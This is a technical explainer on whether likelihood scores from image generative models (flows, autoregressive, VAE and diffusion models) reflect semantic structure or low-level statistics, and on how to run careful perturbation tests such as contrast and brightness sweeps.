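# Robustness tests of image generative models: semantic structure or low-level statistics

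## Likelihood, low-level statistics and semantic structure

An image generative model is a neural network trained on a collection of images to represent the distribution they came from. After training, it can produce new images that resemble the collection. Many such models can also assign a number to how probable an existing image is. Robustness tests measure how much this number changes when the tester alters the image in a controlled way, for example by lowering its contrast or turning the mouth in a face upside down. Researchers call such an alteration a perturbation.

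Researchers have disputed these tests since 2018, when a group at DeepMind found that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave a higher probability to pictures of house numbers, which were not in their training data, than to photographs like those they were trained on. Some researchers concluded that generative models learn how pixels tend to vary and nothing about what pictures show. Others think the probability is a poor measure of what a model has learned.

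### Four families of model

Every family of generative models has the same aim. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the training images as samples from an unknown distribution p_data, and training as adjusting the network until its own distribution p is close to p_data. Closeness is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over real images of log p_data(x) − log p(x). The p_data term does not depend on the network, so minimizing the divergence is the same as maximizing the average of log p(x). But p must sum to one over all possible images, and that sum is infeasible to compute. The families differ mainly in how they get around this problem.

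An autoregressive model treats an image as a sequence. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu, 2016) introduced two such models, PixelRNN and PixelCNN. Both go through an image row by row and output a probability for each of the 256 possible values of the next colour channel, given the pixels already covered. Within a pixel, they predict red first, then green given red, then blue given both. The probability of the image is the product of the probabilities given to its actual channel values. Because the probabilities at each step sum to one, the probabilities of all possible images do too, so the model can compute an image's probability exactly. Scoring an existing image is fast because the steps can run in parallel, but generating one is slow because each step depends on the values generated before it.

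A variational autoencoder (VAE) represents each image as generated from a short hidden code. A decoder network turns codes into images, and an encoder network estimates which codes could have produced a given image. Computing an image's exact probability, p(x), would require summing over every code, which is infeasible, so training maximises a lower bound on log p(x). The bound rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises codes that stray from a simple prior distribution. The gap between the bound and log p(x) equals the encoder's error, measured as a KL divergence, which in practice is unknown for a particular image.

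A normalizing flow is a chain of invertible transformations that carries an image x to a vector z of the same size, trained so that the vectors look like Gaussian noise. Its score has two parts:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|

The volume term on the right corrects for how much the transformation stretches or squeezes space around x. The score is exact, but the layers must be invertible and have determinants that are quick to compute. Most of the numbers below come from Glow, a flow that Kingma and Dhariwal published in 2018. Flows have improved since, but *SRC-Flow* (2026), which reports the best image quality of any normalizing flow, acknowledges that it still trails the strongest diffusion and autoregressive models.

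Diffusion models learn to reverse a fixed procedure that adds noise to a training image in many small steps until only noise remains. To generate an image, the model starts with pure noise and removes it gradually. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) showed that large-scale features appear first and details last. Mathematically, the noising procedure corresponds to a VAE's encoder, and the standard training objective again gives a bound on log p(x). The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) describes diffusion models as the driving force behind today's state-of-the-art systems, so a test that worked only on flows would be of limited interest now.

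Likelihood tests exclude generative adversarial networks (GANs), once the best-known image generators, because GANs define no explicit density to score directly.

### Density, log-likelihood and bits per dimension

Stored images consist of whole numbers from 0 to 255, but flows and many other models treat pixel values as continuous. A continuous distribution gives any exact image a probability of zero. It instead assigns each point a density, meaning probability per unit of volume, and adding up the density over a region gives the probability of that region. The log-likelihood of an image is the logarithm of the density at that image. A higher log-likelihood means that the model assigns more probability to a small region around the image.

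Pixel values are whole numbers, so a model that assigns densities to them can concentrate density in ever narrower spikes at 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its log-likelihood then grows without limit, even on test images. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) explains the standard remedy, which is to add uniform noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel value. The average log-likelihood of the noisy images then cannot exceed the average log-probability that a corresponding discrete model assigns to the originals. This bound stops spikes from inflating the score and lets flows be compared with autoregressive models on the same scale.

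That scale is bits per dimension, the negative log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values and converted to bits:

bits per dimension = −log p(x) / (D × log 2)

Here log is the natural logarithm and D counts every colour value separately, so a 32×32 colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions. The sign flips along the way, and *lower* bits per dimension means *more* probable. The unit has a concrete meaning too: it is roughly the number of bits per colour value that a lossless compressor built on the model would need. To get the total for an image, multiply:

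3.464 bits per dimension × 3,072 values ≈ 10,641 bits

Dividing by 3,072 makes large differences look small. A change of 0.01 bits per dimension is about 31 bits for the whole image, or a factor of nearly two billion in density.

Most of the published figures are for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories such as dogs, horses and trucks. A uniform distribution, which treats all 256 values as equally likely, scores 8.00 on it. In the comparison by van den Oord and colleagues, a multivariate Gaussian scores 4.70 and the PixelCNN 3.14. An improved PixelCNN reached 3.03 in *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders* (2016). *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reports losslessly compressing the set to 2.37 with a cascaded diffusion model.

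### What the bits pay for

Low-level statistics are properties that can be computed from pixels or small patches without knowing what the image shows. Zeng, Lu and Borji (2018), in *Statistics of deep generated images*, measured a typical set of them on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs: the distribution of brightness, the distribution of local contrast, responses to random filters, the sizes of evenly toned regions, and the power spectrum, which records how much of the image's variation is coarse and how much is fine. Photographs are very regular in these respects. For example, averaged over many scenes, power falls off roughly as the inverse square of spatial frequency. The VAE and two GANs that Zeng and colleagues trained produced images with spikes in the power spectrum that photographs lack. A particular type of network layer caused these spikes. The generators of that period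 therefore did not fully reproduce even the low-level statistics of photographs.

Semantic structure is what an image shows: objects, their parts, and relations such as a shadow matching the object that casts it.

The CIFAR-10 figures roughly indicate how much low-level statistics and semantic structure each contribute to the likelihood score. A multivariate Gaussian contains only a mean for each pixel value and a covariance for each pair of values, so it cannot represent an object such as a horse. Yet it accounts for 3.30 of the 5.63 bits per dimension that separate the uniform distribution from the 2025 compressor. Much of the remainder isn't semantic either, since it includes textures, sharp edges and sensor noise. In the diffusion model of *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, more than half of the lossless code described distortions that people cannot perceive.

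A thought experiment in Theis and colleagues shows how little semantic structure might contribute to likelihood. It mixes an excellent model with white noise, so that 99% of the samples are noise and 1% come from the model. The log-likelihood of a real image falls by at most log 100, or 4.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). That is 6.6 bits, or 0.002 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, so the benchmark score barely changes. A difference that matters a great deal to a viewer can therefore change the log-likelihood by only a few bits in a total of ten thousand. Those few bits still matter to the dispute about the 2018 result, which is over whether semantic structure contributes a little to the score or nothing at all.

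### The 2018 comparison

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether generative models can detect out-of-distribution images, which come from a different source than the training images. This use seemed safe because a model that has learned the distribution of its training images should give such images a low likelihood. They trained a Glow model, cut down to fit on one GPU, on CIFAR-10, then computed likelihoods for the CIFAR-10 test set and for SVHN, a set of house-number images cropped from Google Street View. They did the same with two sets of 28×28 greyscale images, FashionMNIST (clothing) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

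| Glow trained on | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training set | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test set | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, test set | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | One constant grey image (all values 128) | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random pixels | 15.773 |
| SVHN | SVHN, test set | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, test set | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST, test set | 1.833 |
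| MNIST | MNIST, test set | 1.262 |

Likelihood fails badly at detecting unfamiliar images. The model assigns house-number images (SVHN) a likelihood 1.075 bits per dimension higher than the kind of photograph it was trained on, or about 3,300 bits per image. The whole SVHN histogram is shifted toward higher likelihood, so the gap is not caused by a few odd images. The same thing happened with SVHN when the training set was CelebA (celebrity faces) or ImageNet.

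A PixelCNN and a VAE, which compute their scores in different ways, also ranked SVHN above CIFAR-10 and MNIST above FashionMNIST. Averaging five separately trained Glow models left the gap nearly unchanged, and the ordering was wrong throughout training. The group also suspected the volume term, which was higher for SVHN and outweighed a slightly lower log p(z). But a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image still scored SVHN higher.

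Swapping the training and test sets removes the anomaly. A Glow trained on SVHN assigns lower likelihood to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN, and one trained on MNIST assigns lower likelihood to FashionMNIST than to MNIST. This asymmetry rules out a general tendency to assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images. The plainer images score higher in both directions, so likelihood flags unfamiliar images only when the training set is the plainer one. Extreme cases fit this pattern. A constant grey image gets 0.589 bits per dimension, while random pixels get 15.773, far worse than the 8.00 they would get under a uniform distribution. Nalisnick and colleagues also found that graying images raises their likelihood, and they attributed the SVHN gap to that dataset's smaller pixel variance, based on a second-order approximation.

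The table also shows that a Glow trained on SVHN itself uses 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN. The model trained on CIFAR-10 uses 0.332 more, or about 1,020 bits per image, because it was never trained on house numbers. This increase is smaller than the reduction that comes from house numbers being such simple pictures.

Nalisnick and colleagues started the argument by suggesting in their discussion that the models "seem to be capturing low-level statistics rather than high-level semantics". A line earlier, they had said they could not conclude that the behaviour was a pathology in deep generative models.

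The finding also holds for newer models. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, trained continuous flows, which replace the chain of transformations with a differential equation and still give exact likelihoods. They report AUROC, here the chance that a random out-of-distribution image gets a lower likelihood than a random test image from the training source; 0.5 is guessing. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and SVHN as the out-of-distribution set, the AUROC was 0.105, so the SVHN house number got the higher likelihood about nine times in ten. With the datasets swapped, it was 0.980. Within CIFAR-10, simple images with constant backgrounds got the highest likelihoods. Diffusion Transformers, an even newer design, can also fail catastrophically at detecting out-of-distribution images, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025).

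### Two readings and four kinds of perturbation

The low-level reading is the strongest form of the 2018 suggestion. Its testable claim is that changing what an image shows without changing its low-level statistics does not change the average log-likelihood.

*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) defends a view close to this one. Kim and Yoon added Gaussian noise to SVHN images before scoring them with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. Once the noise had a standard deviation above roughly 0.01, the ordering of likelihoods flipped to the expected one. In another experiment, they gave the flow only noise, whose strength depended on how closely the original image resembled the training set according to a separate, pretrained network. Detection worked about as well as when the flow received the noisy image. They conclude that entropy (roughly, how unpredictable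 the input is) governs the ordering of likelihoods and semantic content does not. The experiments show that entropy is enough to control the ordering. They provide little evidence about what happens when two sets of images have equal entropy but differ in meaning, because the method works by making the entropies unequal.

According to the semantic reading, the model has learned some of what images show, but low-level terms dominate the total log-likelihood. If this is right, the average log-likelihood falls when an alteration makes the content less plausible and leaves the low-level statistics unchanged. Changing the content without making it less plausible is not enough, since turning a dog into an equally common cat should not lower the average log-likelihood even under a perfect model.

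On this reading the SVHN result need not be a defect. Kim and Yoon quote an identity from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2022) that shows why. Let P be the training distribution, Q the other one, p the model and H the entropy. Then:

average of log p over P − average of log p over Q = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

For a perfect model KL(P‖p) is zero, and the right-hand side can still be negative if P has much higher entropy than Q. Swap the roles and the entropy difference changes sign, which produces the asymmetry. (A related point is that in many dimensions the places of highest density can lie outside the typical set, the region where nearly all samples fall.)

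But the 2018 Glow was far from perfect. If CIFAR-10 compresses to 2.37 bits per dimension, Glow's score of 3.464 is at least 1.09 bits above the optimum, slightly more than the gap in dispute. The identity shows that a correct model could rank the two sets this way, but it can't establish that Glow's ranking has the same cause.

Under both interpretations, low-level statistics strongly affect the score. Distinguishing between the interpretations requires sorting perturbations by what they change.

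| | Low-level statistics kept | Low-level statistics changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Meaning kept** | Example: mirroring a photograph left to right. Both readings predict no average shift. | Example: lowering contrast, blurring, adding noise. Both readings predict a shift, up or down depending on the alteration. |
| **Meaning changed** | Example: turning the eyes and mouth upside down in a face. The low-level reading predicts no average shift; the semantic reading predicts lower likelihood. | Example: swapping animal photographs for house numbers. The low-level reading predicts the shift that the statistics account for; the semantic reading predicts that shift less a penalty for implausible content. |

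Mirroring is a control, so if it changes the average score, something is wrong with the test. Graying belongs at top right, where both readings predict the same result, so even a large effect cannot favour one reading over the other.

The SVHN comparison and the constant grey image are both at bottom right. The readings differ there in principle, but only by a penalty that may be small, and detecting it would first require a precise calculation of a statistical shift of thousands of bits. The evidence that started the dispute is therefore poorly suited to settling it. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) gives an example of the problem in a single scene, where deleting a cast shadow can improve a model's score even though it makes the scene physically wrong, presumably because a floor without a shadow is simpler.

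Most of Fukiage's study falls in the remaining cell, at the bottom left. It tests 25 open image and video generators, using denoising loss as a stand-in for negative log-likelihood. Denoising loss is a diffusion or flow-matching model's error in predicting its training target from a noised image. The altered images have parts flipped in place, either the eyes and mouth of a face or the shadows and reflections in a rendered scene. Across image pairs, the rise in loss correlated with the drop in how natural people found the image, at up to 0.84 for faces and 0.64 for scenes. These correlations suggest that the loss is sensitive to meaning.

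The one good defense of the low-level reading is that flipping a mouth in place also changes the edges around it, and Fukiage claims only to have limited such changes. Upside-down faces provide a check, because making the same flips in them changes the pixels in practically the same way. These flips raised the models' loss much less than flips in upright faces did, and they also disturb human viewers much less.

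## Choosing the score to measure

A perturbation test measures how a score changes when the image changes, and the choice of score depends mostly on the model. Normalizing flows and autoregressive models give an exact log-likelihood. Diffusion models give only bounds on it, numerical estimates of it, or training losses, and so do flow-matching models, which learn a velocity that gradually turns noise into images.

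| Score | Models | Relation to the model's log p(x) | Network evaluations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact likelihood | Flows, autoregressive models | Equal | 1 |
| Lower bound | VAEs | Below it by an unknown amount | 1 per code drawn |
| Lower bound | Diffusion models | Below it by an unknown amount | About 1,000 |
| Probability-flow integral | Diffusion and flow-matching models | Equal, apart from numerical error | 100 or more |
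| Averaged denoising loss | Diffusion and flow-matching models | No fixed relation | 1,000 to 2,000 |
| Learned normalized energy | Networks trained for the purpose | An estimate that can err either way | 1 |

### Exact likelihoods and lower bounds

The log-likelihood of an autoregressive model is a sum over the D colour values of the image:

log p(x) = Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A flow adds log p(z) and the volume term, as described above. In both cases, one pass through the network is enough, and repeating the measurement gives the same result.

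A VAE gives a lower bound:

log p(x) ≥ average of log p(x | z) − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution over codes for the image, p(z) is the prior, and the average is over codes drawn from q. If the bound drops after an alteration, the model may assign the altered image a lower probability. But the encoder may also encode the unfamiliar image poorly, which widens the gap between the bound and the true value.

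Diffusion models have the same problem. Their bound depends on how well the network removes noise. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, write it as follows, for noise of variance t and a very large maximum variance T:

−log p(x) ≤ (D/2) log(2πeT) − ∫₀ᵀ [tD − E(x, t)] / (2t²) dt

E(x, t) is the network's average squared error in recovering x from a noised copy. A denoiser that returned its input unchanged would have an error of tD, so the bracket is the error the network removes. Images that the network recovers with less error are more probable.

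The bound would be exact for a perfect denoiser. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2025) derives the size of the gap for a real network. This gap depends on the network's errors on noised copies of the image being scored, so it can differ between an original and its altered version.

### Integrating along the probability flow

At every noise level, a diffusion network estimates the gradient of the log-density, which is the direction of change that makes a noisy image more probable fastest. The technical literature calls this gradient "the score", hence the term "score matching", but the word is used here in its ordinary sense.

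A differential equation called the probability-flow ODE uses these gradients to turn a diffusion model into a continuous flow. The tester follows the equation from the image x to a nearly pure noise image x_T and adds up the changes in volume along the way:

log p(x) = log N(x_T) − ½ ∫₀ᵀ div s(x_t, t) dt

N is a Gaussian density with variance T, and s is the network's gradient. The divergence, div s, is a sum of D derivatives, one for each colour value. Computing all of them takes a lot of computation for images, so most implementations use Hutchinson's estimator, which estimates the sum using random vectors and is right on average. *Progressive Tempering Sampler with Diffusion* (2025) identifies the finite number of steps and the variance of the random estimates as sources of error. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) adds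 that the network's gradient is also approximate.

*Conditional Mean Flows* (2026) compares density estimators on scientific inference problems rather than images. In its tests, flow matching with an adaptive solver gave the most accurate densities but needed more than 300 steps per evaluation. *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* (2025) trains a model to evaluate likelihoods in fewer than ten steps.

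Another estimate takes less computation. It follows the random path of ordinary diffusion sampling and needs no second derivatives. Karczewski and colleagues show that it requires no extra computation when the model generates an image. With an imperfect network, it overestimates the log-density on average, whereas the lower bound underestimates it. A tester can compute the average difference between the two, and neither estimate's bias can exceed that difference.

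On 512 generated images from each of two diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, the low-compute estimate had correlations of 0.996 and 0.999 with the probability-flow value. The higher correlation came from the model tuned for image quality rather than likelihood. The two estimators therefore rank generated images almost identically.

That agreement may not be close enough to measure small effects. A correlation of 0.996 leaves scatter equal to about 9% of the spread among images. Where images differ by thousands of bits, the scatter can be hundreds of bits, far more than the few bits that semantic structure might contribute. The comparison also covered only images the models had generated, whereas a perturbation test scores images that the model might never produce.

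### The averaged denoising loss

The simplest score for a diffusion model is its own training loss, averaged over noise levels and random draws of noise:

L(x) = average over t and ε of loss(x, t, ε)

Fukiage used 20 noise draws at each of 100 noise levels for image models and 50 for video models. This method requires no differential equation or second derivatives and works with any open model.

The loss is closely related to the lower bound. Suppose the network predicts the added noise, and let ℓ(x, t) be its average squared error summed over all colour values. Substituting ℓ into the bound and subtracting the original from the altered image removes the constants:

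change in the bound on −log p = ½ ∫ [ℓ(altered, t) − ℓ(original, t)] d(log t)

A loss averaged evenly over log t therefore gives the change in the bound, up to a known factor. An average over a model's own timesteps generally weights the noise levels differently, so it doesn't give this change. According to *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026), loss-based likelihood estimates differ mainly in this weighting and in what the network predicts (noise, clean image or velocity).

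Raw losses from different models are not comparable. The difference between a loss of 0.2 for one model and 0.3 for another may reflect only different prediction targets, noise schedules or image representations. Fukiage divides each model's loss changes by their standard deviation across all the image pairs in the task. This puts the models on a common scale, but the result is no longer in bits.

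Text-to-image models also need a prompt, which could affect the loss. Fukiage used an empty or neutral one. Giving nine of the models a short description of the scene instead, the same for both images in a pair, changed the correlations between their loss changes and human naturalness ratings by at most 0.041.

### Learning the log-probability directly

All the diffusion scores so far require many network evaluations, because the network outputs a gradient and the tester has to recover a probability from it. Guth and colleagues train a network to output the negative log-probability, called the energy. The network takes a noisy image y = x + noise and the noise variance t, and outputs a single number, U(y, t).

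Nobody knows the true probability of a photograph, so U can't be trained on correct values. But a model can learn the derivatives of the true energy from examples, because the noise added to each example is known. *Dual score matching* fits two of these derivatives.

The derivative with respect to the image describes how the energy changes when pixel values change:

∂U/∂y = average of (y − x)/t, given y

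Fitting it amounts to denoising, as in an ordinary diffusion model. The derivative with respect to the noise variance describes how the energy at a fixed point changes as the noise spreads probability outward:

∂U/∂t = average of D/(2t) − ‖y − x‖²/(2t²), given y

For each training example, the program computes both derivatives of the network's output and penalizes the squared difference between each derivative and the corresponding expression inside the averages. It weights the two penalties by t/D and (t/D)² to make them comparable in size, then adds them.

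Correct derivatives determine the energy up to an additive constant. To set this constant, Guth and colleagues use the largest noise level, where noise dominates the image and the distribution is almost exactly Gaussian. The average energy of that Gaussian is (D/2) log(2πeT), so they add the same constant to all the network's outputs to make their average at that noise level match this value. The energy of a clean image x is then U(x, 0), which takes one network evaluation to compute.

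Training on the image derivative alone can fail to recover the density, as Guth and colleagues show with an artificial distribution in 1,000 dimensions, an equal mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviations of 1 and 4. Nearly all samples lie in two thin shells, about 32 and 126 from the centre, with almost nothing in between. A network trained only on the image derivative learned the slope of the density within each shell, but the relative heights it assigned to the two shells depended on its random starting weights. Adding the noise derivative recovered the true density, because with enough noise the shells merge and the network can learn their relative heights.

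This matters even for a test that uses only differences between images, because subtraction removes a term that both images share, but not one that varies from region to region.

Later work also supports training on the second derivative. *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences* (2026) notes that training on the image derivative alone can leave a different constant at each noise level. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to noise that varies across an image. Their network could estimate the size and noise level of a corrupted square by finding the most probable settings, but a version trained without the second derivative failed.

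The energy network scores images about a thousand times faster than an ordinary diffusion network. On one A100 GPU, it scores 50,000 images in 12 seconds, while the diffusion network needs at least 3 hours and 20 minutes, even with only 100 noise levels and 10 noise draws per level. The energy network takes longer to train, at 120 hours compared with 32 for the diffusion network. Testers also have to train a new network even if they already have an image generator, so the results show what a diffusion-like network can learn from a dataset, not what a particular commercial model has learned.

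### Testing whether the values are reliable

To check that the energies do not depend on the particular training images, Guth and colleagues split ImageNet in half, trained a separate network on N images from each half, and compared the energies the two networks gave to all 2N images. The energies differed widely when N was small but were nearly the same for every image at N = 100,000. High-probability images required more training data before the energies matched.

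Guth and colleagues put the remaining relative error at roughly 0.1 decibels per dimension, or 0.03 bits. For a 64×64 greyscale image, that is about 136 bits in total, which is small compared with the differences between photographs but large compared with a semantic effect of a few bits. Some of the error probably cancels when a tester subtracts an original's score from that of its altered version. Scoring the same pairs with both networks would show how much.

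Agreement between the two networks also can't rule out a shared bias. They have the same architecture and training objective and learn from the same kind of photographs, so they could converge on the same wrong value. Measuring the bias directly requires the true density, which is available only for artificial distributions like the two shells. Guth and colleagues argue that the bias is probably small because their network gives held-out test images a good average likelihood. But *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators* (2026) points out that, for diffusion models, theory constrains only the average log-likelihood over the data, not the accuracy for a single sample.

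Altered images are even harder to score because training penalizes errors only on noised versions of training images. *Understanding Likelihood in Diffusion Models* notes that this does not determine how the model assigns likelihood to images unlike the training images. Guth and colleagues warn that their energies may be unreliable for out-of-distribution images. Their two-network test used only ordinary photographs, so a tester should repeat it on the altered images.

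### Why half a bit can come from the measurement

Published likelihoods look more comparable than they are. Guth and colleagues collected results for ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, including these:

| Model | Type of value | Anti-aliased images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow (flow, 2018) | Exact | No | 3.81 |
| VDM (diffusion, 2021) | Bound | No | 3.40 |
| Dual score matching (2025) | Estimate | Yes | 3.36 |
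| FM (flow matching, 2023) | Exact | Yes | 3.31 |
| TarFlow (flow, 2024) | Exact | No | 2.99 |

Anti-aliasing smooths an image before shrinking it, which removes fine detail. Using it or not alone changes the score by about 0.3 bits per dimension, more than the difference between several of these models. The conversion from continuous densities to whole-number pixel values can change the score by another 0.1 to 0.5 bits per dimension. For a single diffusion model, switching between the probability-flow integral and the denoising bound can change it by up to 0.5.

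Half a bit per dimension adds up to 6,144 bits on a 64×64 colour image, and is nearly half of the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10, which is 1.075 bits per dimension. A tester therefore has to process every image the same way and use one estimator throughout.

### Scoring images in pairs

The safest quantity to report is the paired difference, the score of an altered image minus the score of its original. This removes constant offsets and most of the effect of the scene's content. In Fukiage's experiments, the median correlations of single-image losses with human ratings ranged from −0.20 to 0.24. For paired differences, the medians were 0.75 for faces and 0.33 for rendered scenes.

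Both images of a pair should receive the same random noise. Some noise patterns are harder to remove than others, so a denoising loss varies from draw to draw, and an unlucky draw for one image could look like an effect of the alteration. If each loss has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two losses has a standard deviation of 1.41σ with independent noise. With shared noise and a correlation of 0.99 between the losses, that figure falls to 0.14σ. Independent noise would need 100 times as many draws to reach the same precision. For each model evaluation, Fukiage used one fixed set of 20 noise images for every picture. The random vectors in Hutchinson's estimator and the uniform noise that testers add to whole-number pixel values should also be shared within a pair, for the same reason.

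Pairing cannot restore information that the model never receives. In many image generators, including Stable Diffusion and FLUX, a separate encoder first compresses the image into a smaller array called a latent, and the diffusion model learns the distribution of latents rather than of pixels. Its loss measures how well it denoises the latent, not how accurately the latent represents the image. If the encoder discards a faint texture or a little pixel noise, the score will barely change even though the image has. The encoder can also distort an alteration, so that the diffusion model receives a change the tester did not intend. For this reason, Fukiage used only models that work directly on pixels when testing ordinary distortions such as blur, added noise and reduced contrast.

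## Changing contrast and brightness and recording the shift

The simplest perturbation test replaces every pixel value x in an image with

x′ = ax + b

and records how the score changes. The factor a multiplies the differences between pixels, so it controls contrast. The offset b raises or lowers all pixels by the same amount, so it controls brightness. If the original has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the altered image has mean aμ + b and standard deviation aσ. At a = 0, every image becomes a uniform patch.

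The tester picks a set of images and a grid of values for a and b, scores every version of each image with the same estimator and random noise, and subtracts the original's score. Plotting these paired differences against a, for each value of b, gives the response curves. Spacing the values of a evenly on a logarithmic scale (0.25, 0.5, 1, 2) makes halving and doubling the contrast equal steps. The plot should show the spread across images as well as the average, because a clear sky and a dense hedge may respond very differently.

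### Defining contrast

Changing the contrast factor a usually changes the brightness too, depending on which pixel value stays fixed. Suppose a photograph has a mean of 180 on the 0–255 scale and its contrast is halved. Scaling about black (b = 0) lowers the mean to 90, scaling about mid-grey, 128, lowers it to 154 (b = 64), and scaling about the photograph's own mean leaves it at 180 (b = 90). The standard deviation halves in all three cases, so any difference between the three scores comes from brightness. Contrast scaling normally means scaling about mid-grey, with b = 128(1 − a). In colour images, but not greyscale ones, lowering the contrast this way also fades the colours, because all three channels move toward the same value.

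Some researchers define contrast differently. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) defines a contrast change as a gamma curve, x^γ, with γ between about 0.14 and 7.4 and pixel values between 0 and 1. A gamma curve leaves black and white unchanged and changes the tones in between. With γ = 2, mid-grey drops from 0.5 to 0.25, so the image darkens as well.

Vision scientists often divide by the mean when they measure contrast. Hepburn, Laparra and colleagues (2023), in *Image Statistics Predict the Sensitivity of Perceptual Quality Metrics*, define contrast as √2σ/μ, where σ is the standard deviation of the pixel values and μ is their mean. Darkening an image by multiplying every pixel value by the same factor lowers the standard deviation but leaves this contrast unchanged, because σ and μ shrink in proportion. Two studies that use different formulas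 can therefore disagree about whether an alteration changed the contrast, and a published result is hard to use without its formula.

### Clipping and rounding

Image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. The table shows how this affects a full-range image when a tester scales it about mid-grey and rounds the result.

| a | Original values lost to clipping | Distinct values left |
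|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | None | 3 |
| 0.1 | None | 27 |
| 0.5 | None | 129 |
| 1 | None | 256 |
| 1.5 | 0–42 and 213–255 | About 170 |
| 2 | 0–63 and 192–255 | 129, nearly all even |

Clipping turns the darkest and brightest regions into flat patches of pure black and white. Models tend to assign higher likelihoods to flat patches, so clipping can raise the score while the stretching of the remaining pixels lowers it. The curve above a = 1 then mixes the two effects. Brightness shifts have the same problem, since adding 40 turns every value above 215 into 255. Leaving the values unclipped doesn't solve this, because a PixelCNN has no output for a pixel value of 300 and a flow has not been trained on one.

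Hepburn and colleagues met this problem when they added noise of a fixed size to 50,000 small photographs. They clipped the results and kept only the images in which clipping had barely changed the size of the noise, which left 48,046. A contrast test can use the same filter, but the filter removes images with large white or black areas. Guth and colleagues found that small objects on blank, often white, backgrounds are among the most probable images in ImageNet. Using only values of a below 1 avoids clipping, so every image can be kept.

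As contrast falls, rounding merges neighbouring shades, and a smooth gradient becomes a few flat bands with sharp steps between them. To study how people's vision responds near the threshold of visibility, Hepburn and colleagues needed test patterns with a contrast below 0.005. They used 0.05 instead, because at the true threshold rounding would have noticeably distorted the patterns or erased them. Raising the contrast leaves gaps between the values in use. At a = 2, shades of 100, 101 and 102 become 72, 74 and 76.

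To measure the effect of rounding, the tester can run a control that lowers the contrast, rounds the pixel values, restores the original contrast, and scores the result. Any difference from the original image's score comes from rounding. If a model needs uniform noise on whole-number pixels, the tester should add the noise after scaling. Otherwise the scaling shrinks the noise too, and at the finest level the image is smoother than anything in the training set.

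### The graying experiment

Nalisnick and colleagues used contrast scaling to test their explanation of the high likelihood of house numbers. They had approximated the difference in average log-likelihood between another dataset Q and the training set P, assuming that both have the same mean image:

average of log p over Q − average of log p over P ≈ ½ Tr[H(Σ_Q − Σ_P)]

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the model's log-density at the mean image, and each Σ is the covariance of a dataset's pixels. For the version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, the relevant entries of H are never positive, whatever weights the model learns. A dataset with the same mean and a smaller variance should therefore get a higher likelihood.

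SVHN fits that description. With pixel values scaled between 0 and 1, its variances summed over all pixel positions are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for the three colour channels, compared with 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10.

By the same reasoning, artificially shrinking a dataset's variance should raise its likelihood. Moving the pixel values of both datasets closer to 128, a change called graying, raised the likelihood of both. The constant grey image from the 2018 comparison is the a = 0 end of this sweep. Based on its score, the total rise for a typical photograph is about 8,800 bits.

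Graying changes the contrast but leaves the objects in place, so it shows that changing contrast alone can raise the likelihood, not that contrast explains the whole gap between the datasets. By the variances above, scaling CIFAR-10 with a ≈ 0.91 would give it the same total variance as SVHN. This reduces contrast by only 9%, while the gap is 1.075 bits per dimension. The approximation is also crude, as the group acknowledged. It describes the log-density near one central image and captures little of the edges, textures and smooth areas that also distinguish the two datasets.

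### Sweeping contrast and brightness separately

In 2025, Guth and colleagues tested changes in contrast and brightness on their energy network, which was trained on 64×64 greyscale ImageNet images. Pixel values, a and b all ranged from 0 to 1. Brightness had minimal effect on the log-probability, while higher contrast lowered it. Contrast never exceeded that of the original image, so "higher contrast" here means closer to the original. VAEs can behave differently because their likelihoods also have a bias toward certain intensities, which contrast stretching helps to correct.

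They also plotted the log-probability of several example images at b = ½, with a running from 0 to 0.5. Stopping at 0.5 keeps every pixel within range, so clipping cannot affect the curves. But the images also brighten as their contrast rises. For example, an image with a mean of 0.4 starts as a uniform grey of 0.5 and ends with a mean of 0.7. This would be a serious flaw if brightness had much effect on log-probability, but the rest of the grid suggests that it doesn't.

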